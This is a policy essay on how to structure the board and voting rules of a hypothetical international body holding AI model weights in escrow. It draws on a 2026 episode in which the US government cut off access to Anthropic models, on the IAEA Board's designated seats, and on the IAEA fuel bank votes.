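# Board composition and voting power in a custodian body for AI weights

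## What the board of an AI weight custodian would decide, and for whom

An AI weight custodian is a hypothetical international body that would keep copies of the most capable AI models and give them to states that had lost access to them. Most states use AI models run by companies in one or two other countries, whose governments can order the companies to cut off access. A custodian would insure states against that loss. Whether anyone should trust this insurance depends largely on who sits on the custodian's board and how they vote, because the states most likely to dominate the board are the same ones that could order the companies to cut off access.

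### Weights, escrow and release

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that these numbers determine how the model behaves, in place of rules that an engineer could read line by line. In practice the weights are a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker.

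Most users never have access to the weights themselves. They send requests over the internet to a model on the company's machines, and the company can cut off their access. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) distinguish between depending on a service that foreigners operate and possessing something that a state can run under its own control. They advise states that cannot build frontier models to keep any weights they lawfully obtain, along with the machines to run them.

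The best models are usually closed, so a state that collected only freely downloadable weights would usually miss them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers tried it on 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models.

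This is the reason for escrow, in which a third party holds something and hands it over when a stated condition is met. Software buyers have long used it. The supplier leaves its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. The nuclear fuel banks apply a similar idea to reactor fuel. For AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow of money or chips, which the United States might deposit to make a promise of restraint believable, and warns that a state with powerful AI might steal its deposit back. Weights differ from money and chips because they can be copied. A company that deposits its weights can still use its own model, but it loses sole control over who else can run it.

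The custodian could release a model in two ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes both for a different scheme, a US-led partnership of allies. In the first, users reach the model through an online interface. In the second, a licensed body in the recipient country receives the model itself and serves it to local users. A state that receives the model can keep running it whatever the custodian later decides, provided it has the chips. Without them, it would depend on the custodian's machines and board for continued access.

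Three groups of states would have a stake in the board. Producer states, in practice the United States and China, are home to the companies that build frontier models. Supply-chain states do not build these models but supply something essential, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print advanced chips. Recipient states would rely on the custodian for access. The imbalance between them is large. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5.

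### The cut-off of June 2026

The situation that recipient states fear has already happened once, for about two and a half weeks. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave some 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they first met its security requirements. A week later it released two newer models built on the same weights: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

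Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out this sequence, and Sobhan (2026) reported it for the broadcaster DW in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI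 models*.

Accounts of European access differ. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that European bodies got Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. That can't be quite right, since Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and the 2 June announcement concerned the older Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an offer of access in early June, but Agence Europe reported that the two sides were still discussing terms. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only about three months after the offer. Techzine reports that by then there was a version 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

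So the order mostly delayed access that ENISA was going to be given, rather than taking away access it already had. Governments were still alarmed, because the order came without warning or published criteria and made no exception for allies. British officials asked for an exception and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, conclude that much of the world now depends on the whims of the US government for frontier AI, and they expect harsher restrictions if progress speeds up.

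A custodian is one of several possible forms of AI benefit-sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term for efforts to help other countries gain economically and socially from AI, and to do so sooner. Countries can share inputs such as computing power, access to the models, or the money the models earn. The motives include growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy aims of the states that do the sharing, and these can conflict. Dennis and colleagues point out that a powerful state could use shared access to press weaker ones into policies against their interests, which would defeat the purpose for anyone seeking self-determination but may be what attracts a state with geopolitical aims. A custodian whose board answered to the producers would be a coercive tool of this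 kind, even if it were international in name.

### Seven decisions

A custodian's staff could look after the files, but some questions would have to go to the board.

- It would accept deposits and updates: which models to ask for, whether the files are complete and actually run, and how old a copy may grow before the depositor owes a new one. A vault full of last year's models is worth little to a state whose attackers have this year's.
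- It would find that a release condition is met, which means ruling that a cut-off has happened and that a particular state is entitled to the weights or the use of the model.
- It would suspend a recipient that leaked the weights, say, or used the model to attack others.
- It would withhold a model it judged too dangerous to release to anyone.
- It would appoint the head, who runs the place between meetings and probably decides what reaches the agenda.
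- It would set the budget, including the cost of guarding the weights and of any machines on which the custodian runs models for others.
- It would amend the charter, the founding document that fixes all the other rules.

The hardest of these is deciding whether a release condition has been met, and the events of June 2026 show how much room for argument there would be. The order named foreigners, but American customers lost the models too, so a board could have disagreed over whether this was a cut-off of foreign states. It would also have had to judge the order without reading it, because the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security, an online law journal, analysed it. A board might also disagree over whether withholding a new version counts as a cut-off. ENISA, for example, would lose nothing in the narrow sense if it never had version 5.1.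 If a charter covered only the withdrawal of existing access, a producer could leave recipients further and further behind by keeping each new model at home.

The same facts could support either a release or a refusal. The US government issued its order after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order looks to a recipient state like the event it was insured against, but the producer sees a safety recall and thinks the custodian ought to withhold the model too. Anthropic tested the reported method and found that several less capable models could produce the same results. This favours the recipients' reading, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale, so somebody without such an interest would have to decide. Recipients can't dismiss the danger either, because *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues,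 2025) makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of the three pillars of benefit-sharing.

### How boards vote

International bodies combine a small number of devices. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designated seat | A board seat that a state gets because it meets a criterion, without winning a general election | The three states with the most advanced AI industries always sit on the board |
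| Weighted votes | Members hold different numbers of votes, usually according to money, use or size | A state that pays 30 percent of the budget casts 30 of 100 votes |
| Equal votes | Each member holds one vote | A state of one million people counts for as much as a state of one billion |
| Supermajority | A decision needs a set share of the votes above one half | With a two-thirds rule and 30 votes, a proposal needs 20 |
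| Blocking minority | A group with enough votes to stop a decision | On that same board, 11 votes are enough |
| Default outcome | What happens if the board reaches no decision | The board adjourns, and the weights stay locked |

If a decision needs a share *q* of all the votes, any group with more than 1 − *q* can block it. Out of 100 votes, this blocking minority is 50 under a simple majority, 34 under a two-thirds rule and 16 under an 85 percent rule. A single member with that many votes has a veto. If the charter requires a share of all votes rather than only of votes cast, a state can also block a decision by abstaining or not attending, without having to defend a "no" vote in public.

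If release requires a yes vote, a minority that can block the vote can cut off a recipient. Suppose a custodian had held Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, with a two-thirds rule for release and 34 of 100 votes held by the United States and its closest partners. The order to Anthropic would have needed no board vote, and access would have stopped that afternoon. If a recipient state had then asked for release and won 66 votes, the request would have failed. The weights would have stayed in the vault, and the recipient would have been as badly off as if the custodian had never existed.

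The blocking states would have needed only a short delay, because the controls lasted 18 days. A request for a technical study and a second meeting in July would have covered the whole period.

A high threshold helps recipients, however, when the board is voting on whether to suspend a recipient or withhold a model, because they then need only a blocking minority to prevent producers from stopping a release that is otherwise due. A charter that requires two thirds for "all important decisions" therefore protects recipients from suspension but also makes it easier for producers to block releases to them. One alternative is a reversed vote, under which release goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it. Votes can also matter less if the weights are encrypted and several states hold pieces of the key, because a holder whose piece is indispensable can block a release that the board has approved.

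### Five tests

No existing board governs AI weights, but many govern something that a few states supply and many need. Five questions make their rules comparable.

1. Can producers stop a release alone? The answer needs two counts, one for a single producer and one for all producers together. The United States and China are rivals, and one might happily vote to release the other's model. A recipient is safer if neither has a veto, and safer again if the two combined fall short of a blocking minority.

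2. Can recipients protect a release? Where release needs a yes vote, they must be able to assemble the full winning share, perhaps with help from supply-chain states that a producer can lean on. Where release is automatic, they need only enough votes to defeat an attempt to stop it. The second is far easier for a large and loosely organised group.

3. What happens in deadlock? This covers more than release. A board that cannot agree on a budget or a new head may leave a custodian that is legally bound to release a model and has nobody to do it and no machines to run it on.

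4. Who can change the rules or the head? Protections against a producer's veto are worth little if the producers can amend them away, or can install a head who never finds that a release condition is met. Recipients need a blocking minority on the charter even if they have one nowhere else.

5. Would producers still join? They hold the only thing that makes the custodian worth having, and a board that recipients control perfectly might preside over an empty vault.

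The fifth test is in tension with the others, and it raises a legal problem. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule placing the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The next administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, but as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the government still has the legal power to impose such controls. An American company might therefore need its government's permission to deposit weights abroad. This would give Washington a veto over deposits, and no voting rule could remove that veto. The companies would also worry about theft and about handing an outside body the product their value depends on.

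A producer still has reasons to accept some loss of control. Foreign customers bring in a growing share of the American companies' revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski also recall that the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own satellite navigation systems. Europe did so despite being a long-standing ally. A producer that wants other states to keep using its models, instead of paying to replace them, has something to gain from a promise it can't break alone. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, sees another gain, arguing that most nations will refuse binding rules on the worst AI dangers unless the same bargain includes access. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which traded restrictions for a promise to share peaceful technology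 that much of the Global South considers poorly kept.

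## The IAEA Board: seats reserved for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the non-proliferation treaty, started out with a job much like a weights custodian's. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to allocate nuclear material for peaceful uses in 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Its founding charter, the Statute of the IAEA, lets member states make nuclear material available to the Agency, but the Board of Governors decides how it is used. A supplier can't insist that its own material go to a particular project. Few states had such material in the 1950s, so a seat on the Board promised a say over the material those states supplied to others.

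All the members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. The Board, now 35 states, runs the Agency the rest of the time. It approves requests for material, can cut off a state that breaks the conditions, proposes the budget, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. The Board formally answers to the Conference, but *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr, 2024) argues that in practice the Board is by far the more important of the two.

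### Thirteen designated seats, 22 elected

Every year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next one. It starts with the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which the Statute defines to include producing uranium and other source materials. The Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. Any area that has none of the ten gets a seat for its own most advanced member. At present that adds three seats, for Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific.

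The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the Far East and Southeast Asia and the Pacific one each. Two more seats are shared among areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Elected members serve for two years and generally cannot serve consecutive terms. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit.

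Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists the whole Board for 2025–26. Removing the elected states (IAEA, 2024; IAEA, 2025) leaves the 13 designated ones: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each member of the Board has one vote. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, which is 18 if all 35 vote. The budget needs two thirds, or 24, so 12 votes can block it. Two thirds of the members must also be present for the Board to decide anything, so 12 states could prevent any decision by staying away. An ordinary majority of the Board can add to the list of questions that need two thirds. If a custodian copied this clause, 18 states could vote to require two thirds for releasing a model, and 12 could then block any release.

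Members usually seek consensus rather than hold formal votes. Fyhr, who works at Finland's mission to the UN organisations in Vienna, says this habit, the "Vienna Spirit", applies even to the budget. He adds that members have been voting more often in the last few years.

### What the producers claimed, and what India feared

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the Agency's archives to reconstruct the negotiation that produced the rules for Board seats. The American draft of 1955 proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical assistance, five would go to other leading producers and contributors, and the General Conference would elect the remaining six. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

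Twelve states met in Washington in 1956 to revise the draft. Most agreed that the leading contributors should have reserved seats, but the extra seats for producers were controversial. Burma warned of a monopoly and Denmark of a new division between unequal groups of nations. Egypt thought that any state claiming a seat for its technical superiority should have to prove it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, replied that there would be no Agency without the producers, who were therefore entitled to their seats. But India's delegate expected a few industrially advanced countries to dominate the Board, and said this would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

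An AI-producing state, or a supply-chain state such as the Netherlands, could repeat Belgium's argument almost word for word. The argument shows that a supplier needs some reason to join, but not how many seats would be enough. Belgium settled for much less than a permanent seat. Under the final text, it shared two seats a year with three other producers (Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and none of the four could hold a seat two years in a row. One more seat went to a supplier of technical assistance. Together with the ten seats for the states most advanced worldwide or in their area, this made 13 designated members out of 23.

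At the full conference on the Statute, in New York that autumn, states proposed two amendments to improve representation for Africa and the Middle East, which the draft treated as a single area. Liberia wanted to split the area in two so that each half would be sure of an elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria wanted to keep it whole but guarantee it two of the ten elected seats. Both amendments failed. Mexico had warned that Latin America would ask for the same, and the states from the Washington talks were unwilling to reopen what they called a "delicate balance". A South African delegate later recalled that the vote on the second amendment had been a tie. Every participating state still supported the final text, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957).

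Some governments believed they had an unwritten assurance instead. By South Africa's account, the Washington group had understood that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to an area. At the first election, in 1957, their candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved two extra elected seats and wrote a guarantee of three for Africa and the Middle East into the Statute. It then again failed to elect an African state to the existing Board, which India called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called second-class membership.

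A recipient state negotiating over a custodian's board should probably give this episode more weight than the speeches. The promise failed because the states that made it did not control the election, and some governments had never agreed to it. The area got its seats once the text providing for them was in force.

### From 23 seats to 35

The Board has grown three times since 1957, and nearly all the growth has been in elected seats. The table uses Mayhew's figures.

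| In force | Designated | Elected | Total | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | Original Statute |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | Guaranteed seats for Latin America, and for Africa and the Middle East |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | No more separate seats for producers of source material; Africa becomes its own area |
| 1984 (formally 1990) | 13 | 22 | 35 | A designated seat for China |
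| Not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | Amendment of 1999 |

Designated members' share of Board seats has fallen from 57 percent to 37 percent, and since 1973 they have no longer been able to outvote the other members. The Board grew because dozens of newly independent states joined the Agency and the non-proliferation treaty gave it new inspection duties in states without nuclear weapons. In 1970 the General Conference approved the enlargement to 34 seats by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions, over the objections of the Soviet bloc.

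Advanced states still had an easier time getting seats on the Board. In 1977 five African and Asian states proposed adding five elected seats, pointing out that Africa had 25 of the 109 members but only 15 percent of the Board's seats. Niger added that it would be absurd if the main uranium-producing areas could not make themselves heard there. Seven years of consultations produced no result. Then China joined, and in 1984 the Board unanimously recommended a new designated seat for it, without discussion. China took the seat that year, well before the amendment creating it was formally in force.

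Western members also considered how reform would affect their ability to block decisions. In 1985 Belgium defended a Spanish plan for a Board of 44 partly because it preserved the "blocking third", and said no reform had any chance without it. The 13 designated members today still have one vote more than they need to block the budget. Under the 1999 amendment there would be 18 designated members on a Board of 43, and 15 votes would be enough to block it.

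### The amendment of 1999 and the states without an area

Before the amendment takes effect, two thirds of all member states must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The Board must also adopt a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm the list. Both votes require 90 percent of those present and voting.

Neither condition is close to being met. Mayhew reports that by 2025, 68 states had accepted the amendment, only eight of them since 2017, and it needed 120. The number required rises as the Agency gains members, according to a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office. It was 96 in 2007. A state that does nothing therefore counts against the amendment, as does every new member until it accepts.

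The list is harder still, because it would have to assign Israel to an area. The Arab states said in 1998 that they would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The 90 percent rule followed in 1999, along with a rule that any later change to the list needs consensus within each area affected. Together, these rules gave the Arab states the safeguards they had wanted. When Mayhew asked several governments whether even a draft list existed, some said there were several, while others said that even having one would be too sensitive.

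Without a list, each area group decides for itself whom to admit, and a state that no group admits can't stand for election to the Board. There were 17 of these "arealess" states, as diplomats call them, in 2023 and 12 in September 2026. Kazakhstan was one of them until 2025, although it is the world's largest uranium producer. In 2021 it told the Conference that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. In 2025 it pressed its case by nominating itself for the Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. The Far East group admitted it that November, as the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) announced. Existing members had been protecting their own turns on the Board. According to a Kazakh communication that the IAEA circulated, South Korea had promised to support Kazakhstan only if South Korea's own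 position on the Board did not suffer.

A custodian with seats for groups of states could have the same problem. If its charter created a recipients' group and let the group's members decide who joined, some recipient states might never be able to sit on the board that insures them. The simplest remedy is for the charter to assign every member state to a group from the start, while there is still something to bargain with.

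### Nobody agreed how to measure "most advanced"

The Statute has never defined "most advanced". Since the first designations, the Board has not disclosed which members it counts as the most advanced in the world and which as the most advanced in their area.

In 1988 a working group tried allocating the seats by six different factors: the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material, and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In 1995 another group considered a Philippine list of criteria that left out the ability to make nuclear weapons, since the Agency deals with peaceful uses. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) records that no suggested criterion won general support. Five delegations preferred to raise the number of states designated as world leaders from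 ten to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would get the new seats.

An expert group then drew up the most developed list of criteria to date for identifying the most advanced states, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces. The list has seven headings: reactors, source material and fuel, safety, research, applications in fields such as medicine and farming, contributions to international work, and non-proliferation. Under these headings the experts listed dozens of indicators and marked how easy each would be to use. Power reactors and patents are easy to count, but assessing a country's capability to design a reactor requires judgement, and the experts conceded that "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament" would be difficult to measure. They disagreed over whether to include money paid to the Agency or a state's record on non-proliferation.

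The list as a whole had fair support, but the experts couldn't agree on how much each item should count. The Netherlands held a designated seat in 2025–26 and South Korea did not. South Korea has more than 20 power reactors and exports reactors, while the Netherlands has one but enriches uranium on a large scale. Either state could rank higher, depending on how much each item counts. The Board's chairman proposed using the list as a guideline without weights, which would have left the outgoing Board with as much discretion as before. The proposal was part of a package that was not adopted.

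### A criterion for AI

A custodian that reserved seats for the states most advanced in AI could measure advancement in at least three ways, and each would produce a different board.

Computing power is the easiest measure to count, but Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China have about nine tenths of it between them. A list of the top ten states would therefore contain two producers and eight states that build few or no frontier models. In the nuclear case, several states had serious programmes by the 1950s. This difference suggests that ten designated seats for AI would be either pointless or a disguised way of seating recipients. Location is also a poor guide to control, because an American company may own the machines in a Gulf or Asian data centre.

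Counting models would identify the producers more directly, but the ranking can change in months, whereas a reactor takes years to build. Somebody would also have to test the models, including unreleased ones. A chip criterion would favour supply-chain states, much as the original Statute favoured uranium producers. The Netherlands would rank near the top for its chip-making machines but low on the other measures. Taiwan would also rank near the top because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but most international organisations don't admit it as a state.

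Who applies the criterion matters at least as much. At the IAEA, the sitting members apply it, and they include the 13 states with the most to lose from a strict reading. In 1982 Spain proposed giving the designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, based on figures that the Agency had verified. The proposal was not adopted. An AI version would be harder to run because companies and governments keep many of the relevant figures secret, which would also make Egypt's old demand for proof difficult to meet.

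A custodian could avoid much of this by tying the reserved seats to deposits. A state would hold a seat for as long as its companies had a complete and recent model in the vault, which the staff have to check anyway. This would give producers a reason to keep depositing, and nobody would have to decide which states are most advanced. It would not help supply-chain states, though. The charter would also need to set a maximum age for models, or a producer could keep its seat with an obsolete one.

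### Is designation worth copying?

The better of the two arguments for designated seats is Belgium's, that suppliers won't join a body in which they have no assured place. The Statute could not enter into force until at least three of five named states (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) had ratified it. The other argument is that a technical agency always needs the most experienced states on its board. India itself accepted something like this in 1969, but a board can get expertise from its staff or from advisers without votes.

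The main criticism of designation is that it keeps the same states in power. Since 2015 Iran has complained at the General Conference of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran has an obvious motive, because the Board has repeatedly censured its nuclear programme, but the membership lists support the complaint. In 1957 ten states held seats as the most advanced in the world or in their area: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten held designated seats in 2025–26, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, though other states had replaced some of them in between, as Argentina replaced Brazil in 1963. A state that loses its designation can also stay on the Board by winning an elected seat, as Brazil did in September 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026).

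The lists show how hard it is to lose a place, but they don't prove that the Board has cheated, because most of these states do have advanced nuclear industries. A state's conduct makes no difference to its designation. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's violation of another member's territory unacceptable in a designated member, but acknowledged that the Statute supported that year's designations. On a custodian's board with these rules, a producer that had just cut off half the membership would keep its seat the following year.

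But it would have only one vote, which is the Board's main advantage for recipients. The United States and China would together hold two of the 35 votes, far too few to stop a release that needed a simple majority. A wider American bloc is a more realistic danger. The 2025–26 Board had 12 NATO members, including the United States, plus Japan and Australia. Those 14 states could have blocked a budget or prevented a quorum, but the other 21 could have outvoted them on a release. The 14 might not have voted together, since the order of June 2026 made no exception for allies.

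Recipients are less able to protect a release. The 22 elected members could approve one without other members' votes, but they would have to attend and agree, and about half of them change every year. The Board must approve each project, considering how useful it is and whether the state could get the material elsewhere. If a state breaks the conditions and does not correct the breach, the Board can also suspend assistance and ask for the material back. This too takes only a simple majority, so recipients could not block it with a third of the votes.

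If the Board approves nothing, the material stays where it is, so deadlock favours whoever holds it. If the General Conference rejects a budget, the Statute only provides for returning it to the Board for another attempt. A custodian would need a better fallback, such as a rule that last year's budget continues.

The charter is well protected against the producers, who can't change it without the approval of two thirds of the General Conference and then two thirds of all the members. The Conference must also approve the Board's choice of Director General. But recipients can't easily improve the charter either, as the 1999 amendment shows, so they would have to get what they needed into the original text.

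Both superpowers joined the IAEA, so its rules were also acceptable to producers. But the Statute required very little of them. Each member decides how much nuclear material to make available and may keep it in its own stores until the Agency asks for delivery. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept a Board on which others might outvote them, because the Board controlled only what they chose to offer. A custodian of AI weights would have to require much more of producers, who would probably want more than one vote in 35 in return. The IAEA Board did not have to vote on a standing reserve of reactor fuel until half a century later, when it considered the fuel banks.

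## The nuclear fuel banks: how recipient states voted on a supply guarantee

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. To make it, an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent found in nature to a few percent. Only a handful of countries do this on a commercial scale. The rest buy from them, and a supplier government that fell out with a customer could order its companies to stop selling. A fuel bank is a stock of low-enriched uranium for states cut off in this way. The two that exist under IAEA rules are a Russian-owned reserve at Angarsk in Siberia and an IAEA-owned bank in Kazakhstan. They are the closest precedent for a custodian of AI weights, and some of the states they were meant to reassure voted on them.

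Suppliers hoped that states with assured fuel would not build their own enrichment machines, which can enrich uranium for bombs as well as for reactors. Some early proposals, including an American one of 2005, would have restricted the recipients' right to enrich, as Anton Khlopkov recounts in a volume edited by Yudin (2011), *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Russia's first draft for a multinational enrichment company at Angarsk admitted only states without enrichment plants, but Russia dropped this condition after Argentina, Canada, South Africa and others made clear that they would not give up the right. Neither fuel bank restricts this right, but many developing countries suspected that a restriction would follow. A state that hoped to train its own frontier models one day might be just as wary of a weights custodian.

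### The votes of 2009 and 2010

Russia offered to stock and maintain a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at its own expense. The reserve would be enough to fill a typical large reactor twice. The Board usually decides by consensus, but Russia asked for a vote on 27 November 2009 and won it by 23 to 8, with three abstentions.

The second proposal came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation. In 2006 it offered $50 million for a bank that the IAEA itself would own, provided that governments added $100 million and the Board approved. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway pledged the money. On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

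The Board does not publish its votes. Horner reconstructed both votes from interviews and press reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, and the table regroups his list.

| States | Angarsk, 2009 | IAEA bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Against | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Against | Took no part |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | Against | Off the Board |
| India, Kenya | Abstained | For |
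| Turkey | Abstained | Off the Board |
| Azerbaijan | Absent | For |
| Ecuador, Tunisia | Not yet on the Board | Abstained |
| 16 other states | For | For |
| 7 other states | For | Off the Board |
| 9 other states | Not yet on the Board | For |

Before the first vote, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, asked the Board to delay its decision. In its *Statement of the G-77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2009), the group called for agreement on common principles first, then a decision by consensus in the General Conference. But the group did not vote as a bloc. Of its 16 members on the Board, eight voted no, two abstained and six voted yes. China also voted yes, although the statement was made in its name as well. Eight days earlier, a Chinese official had told American diplomats that China "had no difficulty" with the plan for a fuel reserve at Angarsk, according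 to the leaked US State Department cable *China Tentatively Supports Angarsk Nuclear Fuel Reserve*. Even if all 16 of the group's members on the Board had voted no, the reserve would have passed by 17 votes to 16.

The reserve received 23 votes, more than enough for a simple majority but one short of two thirds of the full 35-member Board. If the Statute had required two thirds of all members, the reserve would have failed because Azerbaijan, one of its sponsors, was absent.

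### Why the no votes disappeared

Turnover on the Board explains part of the shift between the two votes. Eleven of the 35 seats changed hands. Of the eight no votes that disappeared, three had come from members who left. Nine of the new members voted yes, compared with seven of the members they replaced, so turnover also accounts for two of the five additional yes votes.

The other five opponents were still on the Board in 2010, and none of them supported the second proposal. It is harder to establish what had changed for them, because that proposal differed from the first in several ways.

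The 2010 proposal had a longer diplomatic run-up. Some governments reportedly withheld support in 2009 because they had had too little time to consider the plan, and a European diplomat told Horner that the United States "took some hints" from that vote and lobbied hard before the next one. The United States had also lobbied in 2009. Twelve days before that year's meeting, the State Department instructed embassies, in a cable that later leaked (*Nuclear Fuel Banks*, 2009), to seek a yes from every Board member except Cuba, and an abstention from any government that could not vote yes. Four of the remaining opponents did abstain in 2010. Despite the extra time, the Group of 77 complained in its statement on the day of the second vote that many of its questions still had no satisfactory answer (G77, 2010).

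The 2010 document also had stronger wording on enrichment. In 2009 the opponents and abstainers had worried about Article IV of the non-proliferation treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, attributes this to a diplomat in Vienna and notes that the 2009 resolution already promised to leave those rights untouched. The 2010 document added that a state could receive fuel without giving up the right to develop its own fuel cycle. An American official said this tone came out of talks with other governments.

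Ownership is the difference that matters most for a custodian, but there is little evidence of its effect. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News, IAEA control was meant to give extra assurance of impartiality to states that feared a political cut-off. That sounds plausible, but the opponents' recorded objection in 2009 was about enrichment, not Russia. When the IAEA was to be the owner, the Group of 77 warned against a "donor-driven decision" and wanted donors to have no influence over decisions about the bank.

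India probably switched from abstention to support for mostly unrelated reasons. It could not draw on the bank, said it would like to take part as a supplier, and had been building closer nuclear ties with the United States since 2005.

The opponents probably found less to object to in 2010, but there is little sign that they had come to want the bank. Some of them were also not typical recipients. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, lists Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan among the states with small enrichment plants of their own. These states had enrichment rights to defend and less need for a supply guarantee, so the votes are an imperfect measure of how much dependent states trusted it.

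### How a state would get fuel from the IAEA bank

The IAEA describes the procedure in four steps.

1. A member state that cannot obtain low-enriched uranium for a nuclear power plant asks the Agency for some.
2. The Director General determines whether the request meets the criteria that the Board approved, and keeps the Board informed.
3. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
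4. The plant in Kazakhstan that stores the uranium prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a facility that can turn the contents into fuel.

The request must meet five criteria:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The Agency's latest annual report on safeguards, the inspections that check for military use, concluded that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
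- The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

In the supply agreement, the state promises to use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

The Director General decides individual requests without a Board vote. Khlopkov, writing about Angarsk, which works the same way, explains that the Board may include the states that stopped the supply, and they might try to block the release.

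Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that a Director General could judge a cut-off. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), he points out that the IAEA does not know what is in commercial fuel contracts, and that these contracts typically leave disputes to a three-judge tribunal, which can take months or years. The Angarsk rules deal with this by setting a low standard of proof. The IAEA would consider a claim if there was evidence for it on its face and no clear information to the contrary. In June 2026 Anthropic's public statement would have met that standard within hours.

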